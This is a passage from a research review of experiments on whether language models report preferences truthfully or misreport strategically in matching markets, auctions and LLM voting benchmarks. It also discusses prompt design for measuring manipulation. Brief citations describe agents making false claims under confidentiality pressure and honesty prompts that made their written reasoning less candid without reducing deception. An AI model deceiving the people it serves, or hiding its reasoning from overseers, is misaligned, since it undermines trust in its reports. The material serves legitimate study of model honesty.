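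If all five job seekers are truthful, they get the following places on their own lists.

| Procedure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 4th | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Boston | 4th | 1st | 1st | 5th | 1st |

D does badly under the Boston mechanism. It loses company 2 to C, and by then B and E have taken companies 1 and 3. If D had ranked company 3 first, it would have got its second choice, since company 3 prefers D to E. This is the same strategy as compromising in voting. Ranking company 3 first gains D nothing under deferred acceptance, because company 3 holds D only until C applies there, and D ends up at company 1, as it does with a truthful list.

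E can also gain by misreporting in the adjusted version, but the opportunity is much harder to spot. If E reports truthfully, it gets company 4, its second choice. If E moves company 1, its third choice, above company 4, it gets company 3, its first choice, and D gets its last choice. To see why, E would have to trace four complete runs of deferred acceptance, removing a different hold after each of the first three.

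### What the models submitted

Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under these three procedures and two more, both strategy-proof. The two additional procedures were random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in a random order, and top trading cycles, in which they trade priorities in closed loops.

There were five sets of preferences, or profiles. In profile 1, every company ranks the job seekers identically. Under the adjusted version, someone can gain by misreporting in profiles 4 and 5, but no one can in the other three if everyone else is truthful. The market above is profile 5.

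Each market also had three versions that differed only in their names: a job market, high school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. The two models submitted 75,000 lists in total, with 100 trials for every combination.

Every agent saw the true preferences on both sides of the market, but not the lists the others would submit. The prompt explained the procedure step by step without naming it or mentioning whether reporting truthfully was the best strategy. A list counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's assigned ranking exactly.

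| Procedure | Can a misreport pay? | Truthful lists from the models | Truthful lists from people, in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | Mostly near 100%; 95% on average in profiles 4 and 5 | 45–55% |
| Top trading cycles | No | Similar to the adjusted version; mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | In profiles 4 and 5 | 87% on average in those profiles | 65–70% |
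| Boston | Yes | By far the lowest | Widespread misreporting |

The human figures for deferred acceptance and its adjusted version come from a 2024 experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. Hoshino and colleagues reused its instructions and some of its preference profiles. People were more truthful under the adjusted version, even though only that version lets them benefit from misreporting. The models were more truthful under the original, as theory would predict.

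Top trading cycles doesn't fit this pattern. No one can benefit from misreporting under it, yet Gemini misreported more often under it than under the adjusted version, while GPT-5.2 misreported less often. Misreports under a strategy-proof procedure are the matching equivalent of false manipulations, and Gemini made many of them.

The description of the market mattered a little. On average, truth-telling was about 4 percentage points lower in the job market than in either of the other two, where the rates were almost identical. The drop came from GPT-5.2 under deferred acceptance, its adjusted version and top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues don't establish why. One guess is that text about job hunting contains more advice on acting strategically than text about nursery places.

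Two details make the results harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off, so it may be capable of better strategy than these results show. The deferred acceptance prompt printed in the appendix also includes the extra steps of the adjusted version. This is probably an error in the appendix, because two identical prompts would be unlikely to produce such a consistent difference in truth-telling, but it leaves some doubt about what the models read.

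Not all LLMs are almost always truthful under deferred acceptance either. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that all four older models they tested sometimes misreported their preferences under it.

### Did the misreports pay?

The Boston results are the study's best evidence of strategy. The models that were almost perfectly truthful under deferred acceptance often misreported under Boston, where acceptances are final, and Hoshino and colleagues found that the misreporting agents often benefited. In profile 5, A and D do worst if everyone is truthful, and each can gain by compromising rather than reporting honestly (A by putting company 1 first). They usually ended up with a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been truthful.

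However, the comparison's baseline is a market in which all five agents are truthful, so D's apparent gain could come from something E did. The voting benchmark's oracle changes one ballot and keeps the others fixed, and the same method would have worked here. The Boston prompt also stressed that matches were final and that filled companies were no longer available, which comes close to telling the agents that they could gain by misreporting their preferences.

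Misreporting mostly failed under the adjusted version. Even in profiles 4 and 5, the agents that misreported often got a worse partner than they would have if every agent had told the truth. The gap between 95% and 87% doesn't show that models saw a way to gain, because they were less truthful under the adjusted version than under deferred acceptance in nearly every setting, including those where no agent could gain. They seem to have tried a clever strategy because the procedure was complicated.

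The main exceptions support this reading. In profile 1, GPT-5.2 was about as truthful under top trading cycles as under deferred acceptance, and in the job-market description it was no less truthful under the adjusted version. When every company ranks the job seekers identically, all three procedures amount to letting the job seekers choose in that order, so there is little room for strategy.

The models may also have known the answer in advance. Hoshino and colleagues saw agents mention particular mechanisms and dominant strategies (those that are best whatever the others do) in their written reasoning, although the prompts contained neither. A model that recognizes deferred acceptance can recall from a textbook that it should be truthful, without being honest or working out the best strategy itself.

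### People are a poor yardstick

The models look much more truthful than the people in the 2024 experiment, but the comparison depends heavily on which human experiment is used. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) cites earlier experiments on deferred acceptance with truth-telling rates from 16% to above 90%.

Their own experiment had 324 parents and 216 students, in groups of 18 competing for places at seven schools. A parent who got their top school earned £55. Only 26% of parents were truthful under deferred acceptance and 29% under its adjusted version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confusion doesn't explain these low rates well, because 88% had passed a quiz on the rules within ten minutes. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were less truthful.

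Most of these misreports were harmless. Under deferred acceptance, only 13% of all parents submitted a list that changed their placement, and all of them did worse as a result. Under the adjusted version, the share was 27%, and again nobody gained, although profitable misreports existed. People and LLMs seem to have had trouble with the same thing.

In *School Choice with Appeals*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026) compared deferred acceptance with the Boston procedure, which they call immediate acceptance. Their 1,022 participants ranked three schools in each of ten rounds. The truth-telling rate was 29% under deferred acceptance and 28% under Boston. When participants could appeal against a rejection, the Boston rate rose to 39%, because appeals made an ambitious first choice less risky.

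Rates of truth-telling were similar under the two procedures, but the consequences of misreporting were very different. Cerrone and colleagues reran the procedure after replacing one person's list with the truthful one and leaving everyone else's unchanged. Under deferred acceptance, about nine in ten misreports made no difference to the person's assignment, and the rest made it worse. Under Boston, almost two thirds changed the assignment, and about 40% of those improved it.

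Older experiments generally found more misreporting under Boston than under deferred acceptance, so this equality doesn't always hold for people. But it shows why a misreporting rate alone is weak evidence about strategy. The LLM result is more informative because the rate changed sharply with the procedure, not because 95% is higher than 29%.

### Bids in auctions

In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the price is the second-highest bid. The best bid is always the bidder's true value. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) explains that bidding higher can't lower the price and risks winning at a loss, while bidding lower only risks missing a profitable win.

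Suppose the item is worth 30 to a bidder and the winner pays the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 25, a bid of 24 misses a profit of 5. If it is 35, a bid of 36 wins the item at a loss of 5.

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding the true value never earns a profit. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the same maximum, in theory each should bid two thirds of its value. If both rivals do this, the chance of beating them with a bid of b is proportional to b², so a bidder with value v has an expected profit proportional to (v − b)b², which is largest at b = 2v/3.

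In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran both auctions with three copies of the same model and values between 0 and 49. The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published statistics.

| Bidder | Second-price | First-price |
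|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), bid almost exactly right in both auctions. In the second-price auction, its bids differed from its true value by an average of about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 49, compared with about 2 for GPT-4o.

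GPT-5-mini's first-price bids are better evidence about its honesty than its second-price bids. A bidder that always bids its true value would match the recommended bid in the second-price auction but exceed it by 50% in the first-price auction. GPT-5-mini's first-price bids deviated from the recommended bid by 0.1%. It bid its value when that was the best bid and a third less when it wasn't, so its accurate second-price bids are evidence of strategy rather than a habit of telling the truth.

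The larger models without extended reasoning bid less accurately. In the second-price auction, four out of five of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids and all of Gemini's were too low, while Claude's were more often too high. People mostly bid too high. In the first-price auction, all three models usually lowered their bids less than recommended.

A crude habit of always bidding a tenth below value would explain much of this apparent partial honesty. A bidder with that habit would miss by 10% in the second-price auction and by 35% in the first-price one, which is roughly the pattern of GPT-4o's scores.

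All of these models were instructed to make maximizing expected profit their top priority, so the auctions measure ability rather than willingness, in the terms used earlier for voting. GPT-5-mini also didn't bid well in every auction. When the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of it, the model missed the benchmark by 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules.

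### From matching and auctions to ballots

The clearest lesson for voting is that these models do not always report truthfully. They misreported an assigned ranking or value when the procedure rewarded it, at least when the prompt gave them a goal. The auction prompts stated a goal explicitly. Hoshino and colleagues also tested a negotiation version of their market, and the prompts they printed for it instructed each agent to get a match as high as possible on its true list. If the ranking prompts contained the same line, a neutral prompt might produce fewer misreports.

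The results also give some support to the prediction by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues that LLM voters will find more profitable ballots under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The models did well at finding profitable misreports under the Boston mechanism, which usually means giving up on a popular first choice in favor of something attainable. Voters gain under plurality in the same way. The models did badly under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where the agent has to trace a chain of rejections through several rounds, and instant-runoff voting can require similar work.

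The high truth-telling rates don't carry over to voting. A model in a matching market can recall that truthful reporting is best under deferred acceptance, and it needs no further reasoning. But under each of the five rules in the voting benchmark, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely, so an LLM voter trying to get the best winner has to check in each election whether a sincere vote is its best choice.

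The voter's task is easier in one respect. In the benchmark, the voter sees the other ballots exactly as cast, while the job seekers had to guess whether their rivals would be truthful. D's misreport under Boston works if the others are truthful, but if C also played safe and put company 3 first, D would lose that place and end up at company 4 or 5.

A low bid in a first-price auction also isn't a lie in the ordinary sense, because nobody takes a bid as a statement of what the item is worth. Ranking companies on a form that asks for a "Choice Ranking List" is somewhat closer to stating a preference, and casting a ballot may be closer still. Training data contains a great deal about honesty and civic duty in elections, and probably less about either in sealed-bid auctions. If calling a school a company can shift truth-telling by 4 points, calling the whole procedure an election could easily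 shift it by more.

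## Which parts of a prompt could change how often a model manipulates?

The benchmark's four prompts contain the same description of each election and the same final instruction to output only a ballot. They differ in a sentence or two before that instruction, and the expert prompt also has a different opening.

| Prompt | Wording that differs |
|---|---|
| Sincere | "Please cast your ballot according to your true preferences." |
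| Strategic | "You may submit any valid ballot." A goal follows, which is "to obtain the most preferred possible winner" by the voter's true ranking. |
| Civic | "Voting honestly is important for collective decision making." |
| Expert | "Determine the ballot that gives you the best achievable winner under the rule." The opening makes the model a "computational social choice expert" acting as the voter. |

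Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues hypothesize that the discovery rate will be higher under the strategic prompt than under the sincere one, and even higher under the expert prompt. They also expect less false manipulation under the civic prompt than under the strategic one.

The paper uses the sincere prompt to test whether a model fills in a ballot as asked, and the strategic and expert prompts to test its reasoning when it has a direct incentive. It uses the civic prompt to test whether an appeal to honesty suppresses strategy or reduces false manipulation. The paper doesn't explain why there is no neutral prompt or why each framing has only one wording.

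### Five ingredients

The four prompts combine five ingredients.

| Ingredient | Sincere | Strategic | Civic | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to vote truthfully | Yes | | | |
| Permission to cast any ballot | | Yes | | |
| Stated goal | | Yes | | Yes, in other words |
| Appeal to honesty | | | Yes | |
| Expert role | | | | Yes |

Any of these can change a ballot in up to three ways. The model may simply do what the prompt says. It may interpret the task differently, for example as electing a good winner rather than reporting a ranking. Or it may calculate better, because the wording leads it to compare more ballots or count more carefully.

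The instruction to vote truthfully works mainly because models obey it, but it is ambiguous. In the earlier Borda election, a voter who buries *b* to elect *a* could fairly claim to vote "according to" its true preferences, since the ballot serves them. A model that manipulates under the sincere prompt may therefore have interpreted the instruction this way rather than ignored it. An instruction to list the alternatives in order of preference would be less ambiguous.

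Telling the model it may cast any ballot gives it no reason to misreport its ranking, so obedience can't easily explain an increase in manipulation. This permission should matter most to a model that had assumed its ballot must match its ranking. A model could also take the permission as a hint that the experimenter expects an insincere ballot. If it then misreported without calculating whether doing so would help, it would produce false manipulations.

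A stated goal can work in all three ways, so it probably has the strongest effect of any part of the prompt and is the hardest to interpret. A model that misreports its preferences to reach the goal is following instructions. Stating the goal also makes it clear that the winner is what counts, which gives the model a reason to work out who would win under different ballots. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated goal was among the strongest of 12 influences on whether models took actions that people would disapprove of.

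The appeal to honesty is worded as a remark about voting, but a model may well treat it as an order. Its effect may also be small when another part of the prompt conflicts with it. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents with information to keep confidential. When their instructions included an extra paragraph asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. Their written reasoning changed more. Without the paragraph, 21 of the 30 acknowledged beforehand that the claim was false, but only 12 of the 28 did with it. An honesty appeal in a voting prompt could likewise make models less open about voting strategically without making them do it less often.

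The expert role might make the model better at calculating how to manipulate, since computational social choice is the field that studies manipulation. It might also make the vote look like a textbook exercise, where misreporting deceives no one, so a model that would hesitate to misreport as a voter might do it readily as an expert. The role could therefore raise both the ability and the willingness to manipulate, which the discovery rate doesn't separate.

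### What the four prompts can't separate

The strategic prompt changes three ingredients of the sincere prompt at once, dropping the order to be truthful and adding the permission and the goal. A model that follows instructions would vote sincerely under the sincere prompt and try to manipulate under the strategic one. The hypothesis about these two prompts will probably hold, but mostly because models do what the prompt tells them.

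Two hypothetical models show how little this comparison would settle.

| Hypothetical model | Discovery rate, sincere prompt | Neutral prompt | Strategic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere unless it has a goal | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Strategic unless it has an order to be truthful | 0% | 80% | 80% |

These models would get identical scores under the sincere and strategic prompts, although they vote in opposite ways when nobody tells them how to vote. A neutral prompt would distinguish them, but the benchmark doesn't have one. The civic prompt is the closest to neutral because it gives the model no goal and no order, but if a model voted sincerely under it, the prompt's appeal to honesty could be the reason.

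Other researchers have included a default condition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares models given no special instruction with models told to deceive or to put the task first. The task-first instruction made models less misleading than their default in a bargaining game, but it could make them more misleading where the goal was vaguer. The default condition was needed to show that the effect went in both directions.

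The hypothesis about the expert prompt has a similar problem, because that prompt differs from the strategic prompt in several ways. It adds the role, drops the explicit permission, rewords the goal and turns it into a command to "determine" a ballot. If discovery rises, any of these changes could have caused it. If discovery stays the same, the role may have raised it while the missing permission lowered it.

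Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues say that a better result under the expert prompt would suggest that failures under ordinary prompts come from limits in reasoning or in how the task is put, not from a lack of strategic capability. This reading is sensible, but it combines two explanations that need different remedies. The model may miscount the election, or it may not realize that it is allowed to vote strategically.

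The hypothesis about the civic prompt could hold even if the appeal to honesty has no effect. In a non-manipulable election, a model that judges ballots only by who wins may have no reason to prefer the sincere ballot over others that elect the same alternative, and the strategic prompt explicitly allows any of them. The strategic prompt could therefore increase false manipulation, which would make the rate under the civic prompt lower by comparison.

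The hypothesis also leaves out elections in which a model could gain by misreporting. Where it can't gain, it has no incentive to vote insincerely. A more revealing test would add the appeal to an otherwise identical prompt and check whether the discovery rate falls in manipulable elections.

### Eight prompts instead of four

A factorial design solves most of these problems. It tests every combination of the prompt's parts, with each part either included or left out. Three parts (goal, permission and honesty appeal) make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts.

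| Goal | Permission | Honesty appeal | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | Neutral |
| Yes | | | Goal only |
| | Yes | | Permission only |
| | | Yes | The benchmark's civic prompt |
| Yes | Yes | | The benchmark's strategic prompt |
| Yes | | Yes | Goal and honesty |
| | Yes | Yes | Permission and honesty |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |

Running all eight prompts on 600 elections with four models takes 600 × 4 × 8 = 19,200 replies, twice the 9,600 in the original plan. Every reply helps to estimate all three effects. For each model, the 300 manipulable elections would produce 1,200 replies with the goal and 1,200 without it, and the same split applies to the permission and the honesty appeal.

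The design also shows when the effects of ingredients overlap. Suppose a model's discovery rate is 5% under the sincere prompt, 20% under the neutral one, 45% with permission only, 75% with the goal only and 80% with both. The original benchmark would show the rise from 5% to 80%, and the larger design would show that 15 of those 75 points come from removing the order to be truthful. Permission alone adds 25 points to the neutral rate and the goal alone adds 55, but together they add only 60. The goal already produces most of the effect of permission, presumably because a model with a goal acts as if it had permission.

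One extra prompt each could test the order to be truthful and the expert role, so neither needs its own switch. The first would add the order to be truthful to the neutral version, and the second would add the expert role to the goal-only version without changing the wording of the goal. That would make ten prompts and 24,000 replies in total.

A prompt can describe what the voter wants ("you care only about which alternative wins") or command the model to get it. Comparing the two could help show whether a model manipulates because it is obeying a command or because the prompt has changed its task. If the description raises the manipulation rate as much as the command does, the model is acting on information about its interests, but if only the command raises it, obedience is the better explanation. The benchmark's strategic and expert prompts differ in roughly this way, but they also differ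 in whether they give the model an expert role.

The neutral prompt is neutral only in that it gives no advice on how to vote. It still contains hints. It lists the other ballots and the tie-breaking order, which an honest voter doesn't need, and it calls the voter's ranking "true", which suggests that a ballot could differ from it. Such details can matter. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a story pushed models toward self-interested choices.

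### Effects that differ between models

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan a regression that gives each prompt one effect for all four models. This is risky because a prompt can have opposite effects on different models, which a single average would hide. An, Song and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions, switching five prompt features on and off in all 32 combinations. They estimate that one feature, an order to obey the user without arguing, multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.4 for Qwen3-Max and by about 0.44 for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

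An and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate regression for each model. The equivalent for the eight voting prompts is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + gG + aA + hH + xGA + yGH + zAH + rule + size.

Here p is the chance of a profitable manipulation. G, A and H show whether the prompt contains the goal, the permission to cast any ballot and the appeal to honesty, respectively. Each equals 1 if its ingredient is present and 0 if it isn't. The numbers g, a and h measure the effect of each ingredient alone, while x, y and z measure how the effect of one ingredient changes when another is present. For example, if y is strongly negative, the goal has much less effect when the prompt also appeals to honesty. The last two terms adjust for the voting rule and the number of alternatives.

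If a model never manipulates without the goal, the estimate of g becomes infinite, so researchers should also publish the eight raw discovery rates for each model.

### One sentence is not a framing

Even eight prompts couldn't separate the effect of an ingredient from the effect of its wording, because each ingredient would still have only one wording. If the civic sentence reduced manipulation, the cause could be its appeal to honesty or something particular about the phrase "collective decision making". *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026), by one of the voting benchmark's five authors, presents a separate benchmark that tests whether models' choices stay the same when the wording changes but the payoffs don't.

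People can't reliably judge which wordings a model will treat as equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators mostly agreed that pairs of rephrased prompts asked for the same task, but the models still answered them inconsistently. None of six kinds of variation in wording, including role framing and instruction syntax, consistently improved agreement between models, so no wording is obviously safe.

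Running more elections doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose equally good wordings of a framing produce discovery rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers compare two framings with one wording each, the choice of wording alone gives the difference a margin of error of about 28 points (1.96 × 10 × √2). With five wordings of each framing, the margin falls to about 12 points.

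*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a related mistake, which psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treat one sample as representative of all the samples they could have drawn, and attribute the variation they ignored to something else. The paper discusses treating a single reply as typical of a prompt, but the same problem arises when a single sentence is used to represent a framing.

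Researchers could test five wordings and keep the total at 19,200 replies by assigning a fifth of the elections to each wording. Each combination of voting rule and size has 20 manipulable elections, so each wording would get four per combination, or 60 across the benchmark. Running every wording on every election would give a cleaner comparison but take 96,000 replies. The neutral prompt has no added sentence to rephrase, but researchers could vary its fixed text too.

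The prompt wordings being compared must not contain different hints. "Try to get the winner you like best" states a goal, whereas "compare the ballots and choose the one that works best" also explains how to reach it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had this problem with three descriptions of a bluffing game that were meant to be equivalent. GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often under two of them as under the third. However, only the third used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of legal claims more prominently. They concluded that separating these influences would require a factorial design, which they had not run.

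Researchers may also be tempted to adjust the prompt's sentences until one of them has a large effect. Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise their scenarios to get any bad behavior at all, so they tried each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions to avoid tuning a scenario to the effect they hoped to find. Voting researchers could test revisions the same way on a separate set of practice elections, then finalize the wordings before the main run.

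The names and order of the alternatives could also matter. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that models favored certain labels and positions, and that the strength of these biases depended on how the question was framed. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't help. The names and order should therefore vary between elections but stay the same across all prompts for the same election.

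### Which instruction comes first

Two of the eight prompts contain both a goal and an appeal to honesty. Their order may determine which has more influence. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalizing the same word. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, this share was 23% to 63%.

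If the goal always came before the appeal to honesty, a model that gives priority to whichever sentence comes first might appear to give priority to winning. Half the elections should therefore put the appeal to honesty first. The effect of order may be weaker in voting than in these experiments, because the two sentences don't conflict in a non-manipulable election, where the sincere ballot satisfies both.

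Researchers can't count on models to point out conflicts between instructions. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions showed any sign of mentioning the conflict or hedging. The voting benchmark also discourages such comments by asking for only a ballot.

Where an instruction appears in the prompt also matters. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system message, which the model receives before anything from the user. The benchmark's templates don't specify which kind of message to use. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions. Each model followed at least 94% of the instructions when they appeared alone, but when they conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system instruction ranged from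 10% to 96%.

Compared with a control that put both instructions in the user's message, moving one of them to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. A company might well put an appeal to honesty in the system message and let users set the goal. These results suggest the outcome would depend heavily on the model. The main experiment should keep everything in one user message, and a separate experiment should test splitting the instructions between the two messages.

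### Room to calculate

The limit of 256 tokens per reply could interfere with the comparison between prompts. The expert prompt asks the model to "determine" the best ballot, which may lead it to write out the count and run out of tokens before it gives a ballot. The benchmark would record that reply as invalid, and an invalid reply can't count as a discovery. The expert prompt could then score worse because it encouraged more careful work.

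Pechon-Elkins and Chun had this problem with a limit four times as high. Kimi K2, a model that reasons before it answers, used up its 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing in 1,274 of 1,280 moves in the bluffing game. Their software silently replaced each empty reply with a fixed move, and they later had to withdraw their findings about the model's strategy. The voting benchmark reports invalid ballots separately, so the same failure would be visible there. It would still be better to raise the limit and report the invalid rate for each prompt.

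Strict scoring can also make results differ between prompts. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of the sensitivity to wording in tests of seven models came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. The benchmark's parser accepts most ways of writing a ranking, so the risk is smaller here. Somebody should still read a sample of the invalid replies from each prompt.

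More room to reason could also change a model's willingness to manipulate. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. An LLM voter with more room to reason might find more profitable ballots but be less willing to cast them. Under a neutral prompt, these changes could cancel out and leave the discovery rate unchanged.

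Reasoning may also change how much the wording matters. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) uses 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models less dependent on the description on average. This effect was largest in games with an explicit table of payoffs, but reasoning made models more dependent on the description in a game about accepting or rejecting an unfair offer. A voting prompt that states a goal resembles the games with payoff tables, while an appeal to honesty might raise the same kind of moral considerations as the unfair offer. All eight prompts are therefore worth running with and without step-by-step reasoning, at least on some of the elections.

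### Which results would support which explanation?

With these additions, the competing explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is strategic by default | High discovery under the neutral prompt, with little added by permission or a goal |
| It assumed that a ballot must match its ranking | Low discovery under the neutral prompt, but a clear rise with permission alone |
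| It pursues a goal when it has one | Little change with permission alone, but a large rise with the goal alone |
| It gives weight to honesty | Lower discovery when the appeal joins the goal, in either order, though the model can still identify the best ballot in a puzzle |
| The expert role improves its calculation | More discoveries and fewer near misses when only the role changes |
| One phrase is responsible | Differences between wordings of a framing as large as those between framings |

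Interpreting a change in the discovery rate also requires checking the false manipulation rate. If permission raises discovery from 20% to 30% but also makes the model misreport in most non-manipulable elections, the extra discoveries could be luck.

Near misses help to show whether a prompt changes a model's willingness to misreport or its ability to work out a profitable ballot. Suppose a model under one prompt finds a profitable ballot in 20% of manipulable elections and has near misses in another 20%. If adding a sentence to the prompt changes these figures to 30% and 30%, the model is misreporting more often with the same success rate, which suggests greater willingness. If they change to 30% and 10%, the model is misreporting as often as before but choosing better ballots, which suggests better calculation.

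Real results may be less tidy, because a model that calculates better will also find opportunities to manipulate that it used to miss. It would then misreport more often in manipulable elections, even if it had always been willing to. In non-manipulable elections, better calculation should make it misreport less, while greater willingness alone would make it misreport at least as often as before.

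## How far has wording moved LLM choices in comparable experiments?

Nobody can yet fill in that table for voting, but three experiments from 2026 measured how wording affects other choices. The effects ranged from almost nothing to a complete reversal. The first experiment reworded a hypothetical life-and-death vote, the second added explanations to auctions and school admissions, and the third removed every mention of strategy from a simulation.

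### Two wordings of one vote

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to choose between two options. Option A is always safe, but anyone who chooses option B dies if fewer than half of all people choose it. A voter gains nothing by choosing B, but may help save others who choose it.

Each model received the question in two wordings. In the individual wording, every living human must choose. "You" will survive if you choose A, but will die if you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B. In the collective wording, everyone survives if more than 50% choose B, but those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A. Both wordings end with an instruction to answer only "A" or "B".

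Every model answered each wording 20 times, in separate conversations with no other instructions. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 replies (4.3%) under the individual wording and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the collective wording.

| Family | Models | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, collective wording | No usable choice, individual / collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 2% / 0% |
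| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 0% / 0% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | 0% / 0% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | 15% / 18% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 25% / 29% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 2% / 9% |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | 1% / 21% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 14% / 13% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 0% / 0% |

The last column covers refusals and other replies without a clear choice. There were 98 under the individual wording and 166 under the collective one, and Claude models gave more than half of them. Wang and Zhang count these replies as not choosing B, which hides how completely some model families switched from A to B. Every usable Claude answer was A under the individual wording (210 replies) and B under the collective one (200 replies). Excluding unusable replies, the overall share choosing B is 4.5% under the individual wording and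 76.5% under the collective one.

The figures for families with few models are rough. Wang and Zhang set the temperature to 0.1, so a model tends to repeat its answer, and 20 trials provide little more information than a few would. DeepSeek's 25% could come from one of its three models choosing B in 15 of its 20 trials. DeepSeek was the only family whose shift was not statistically significant. With 82 models, however, chance can't explain an overall shift of 64.5 points.

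### Are the two wordings equivalent?

Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent and present a table in which the deaths in each case are the same under every wording. The table adds several details that the prompts leave out.

| Question | Individual wording | Collective wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Every living human | Not stated |
| Is A safe if most people choose A? | Stated | Implied, since only those who chose B die |
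| Does B save its voters if most people choose B? | Implied | Stated, along with everyone else's survival |
| What happens to those who chose B at exactly 50%? | They survive, by implication | Not stated |

The tie probably matters little, because an exact tie is very unlikely in a large electorate. The safety of A matters more. A careful reader can work it out from either wording, but only the individual wording states it outright. The collective wording is the only one that mentions everyone surviving.

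So the 64.5-point shift can't be attributed to a cooperative tone alone. Some models may have chosen B because the prompt emphasized other people, and others because they didn't infer that A was safe. Adding "If you choose option A, you will survive" to the collective wording would help separate these explanations. If most of the shift then disappeared, missing information would be the better explanation.

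A comparison in the appendix partly supports the missing-information explanation. Under the collective wording, models chose B in 81.1% of replies without visible reasoning and 25.4% of replies with it. Under the individual wording, the figures were 5.4% and 0.3%. The gap between the wordings was about 76 points without visible reasoning and 25 points with it, perhaps because models that reason worked out that A was safe. But Wang and Zhang describe this analysis as exploratory, and the two sets of replies may come from different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the smaller gap.

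They also hypothesize that wording has more influence on models that can't communicate with each other. Their experiment can't test this, because none of the models could communicate.

The vote measures cooperation rather than strategic voting as the benchmark defines it. The models had no assigned ranking, so they had no sincere ballot to depart from. A model that cares only about its own survival should choose A, and one that cares about everyone may choose either option, depending on what it expects others to do. The experiment also shows that two descriptions of nearly the same rule can produce opposite votes.

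### Explanations that help and questions that hurt

Zhu and colleagues could measure errors more cleanly because they used second-price auctions and school admissions by deferred acceptance, where any untruthful bid or ranking counts as a mistake. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which were old models by September 2026. They chose models that could follow the tasks but still made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement.

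One change replaced the single sealed bid with a rising price, and the models decided at each step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder won and paid the price at which the last rival had dropped out, so the rules for winning and paying were in effect the same as with sealed bids.

The rising price makes the best strategy easier to see. Suppose again that the item is worth $30 to a bidder. In the sealed auction, the bidder can see that $30 is the best bid only by checking how it compares with other bids for each possible rival bid. When a rising price has reached $20, leaving earns nothing, while planning to stay until $30 can't lose money and might gain some. The bidder can see this without considering what the rivals might do. Economists call such a procedure *obviously strategy-proof*.

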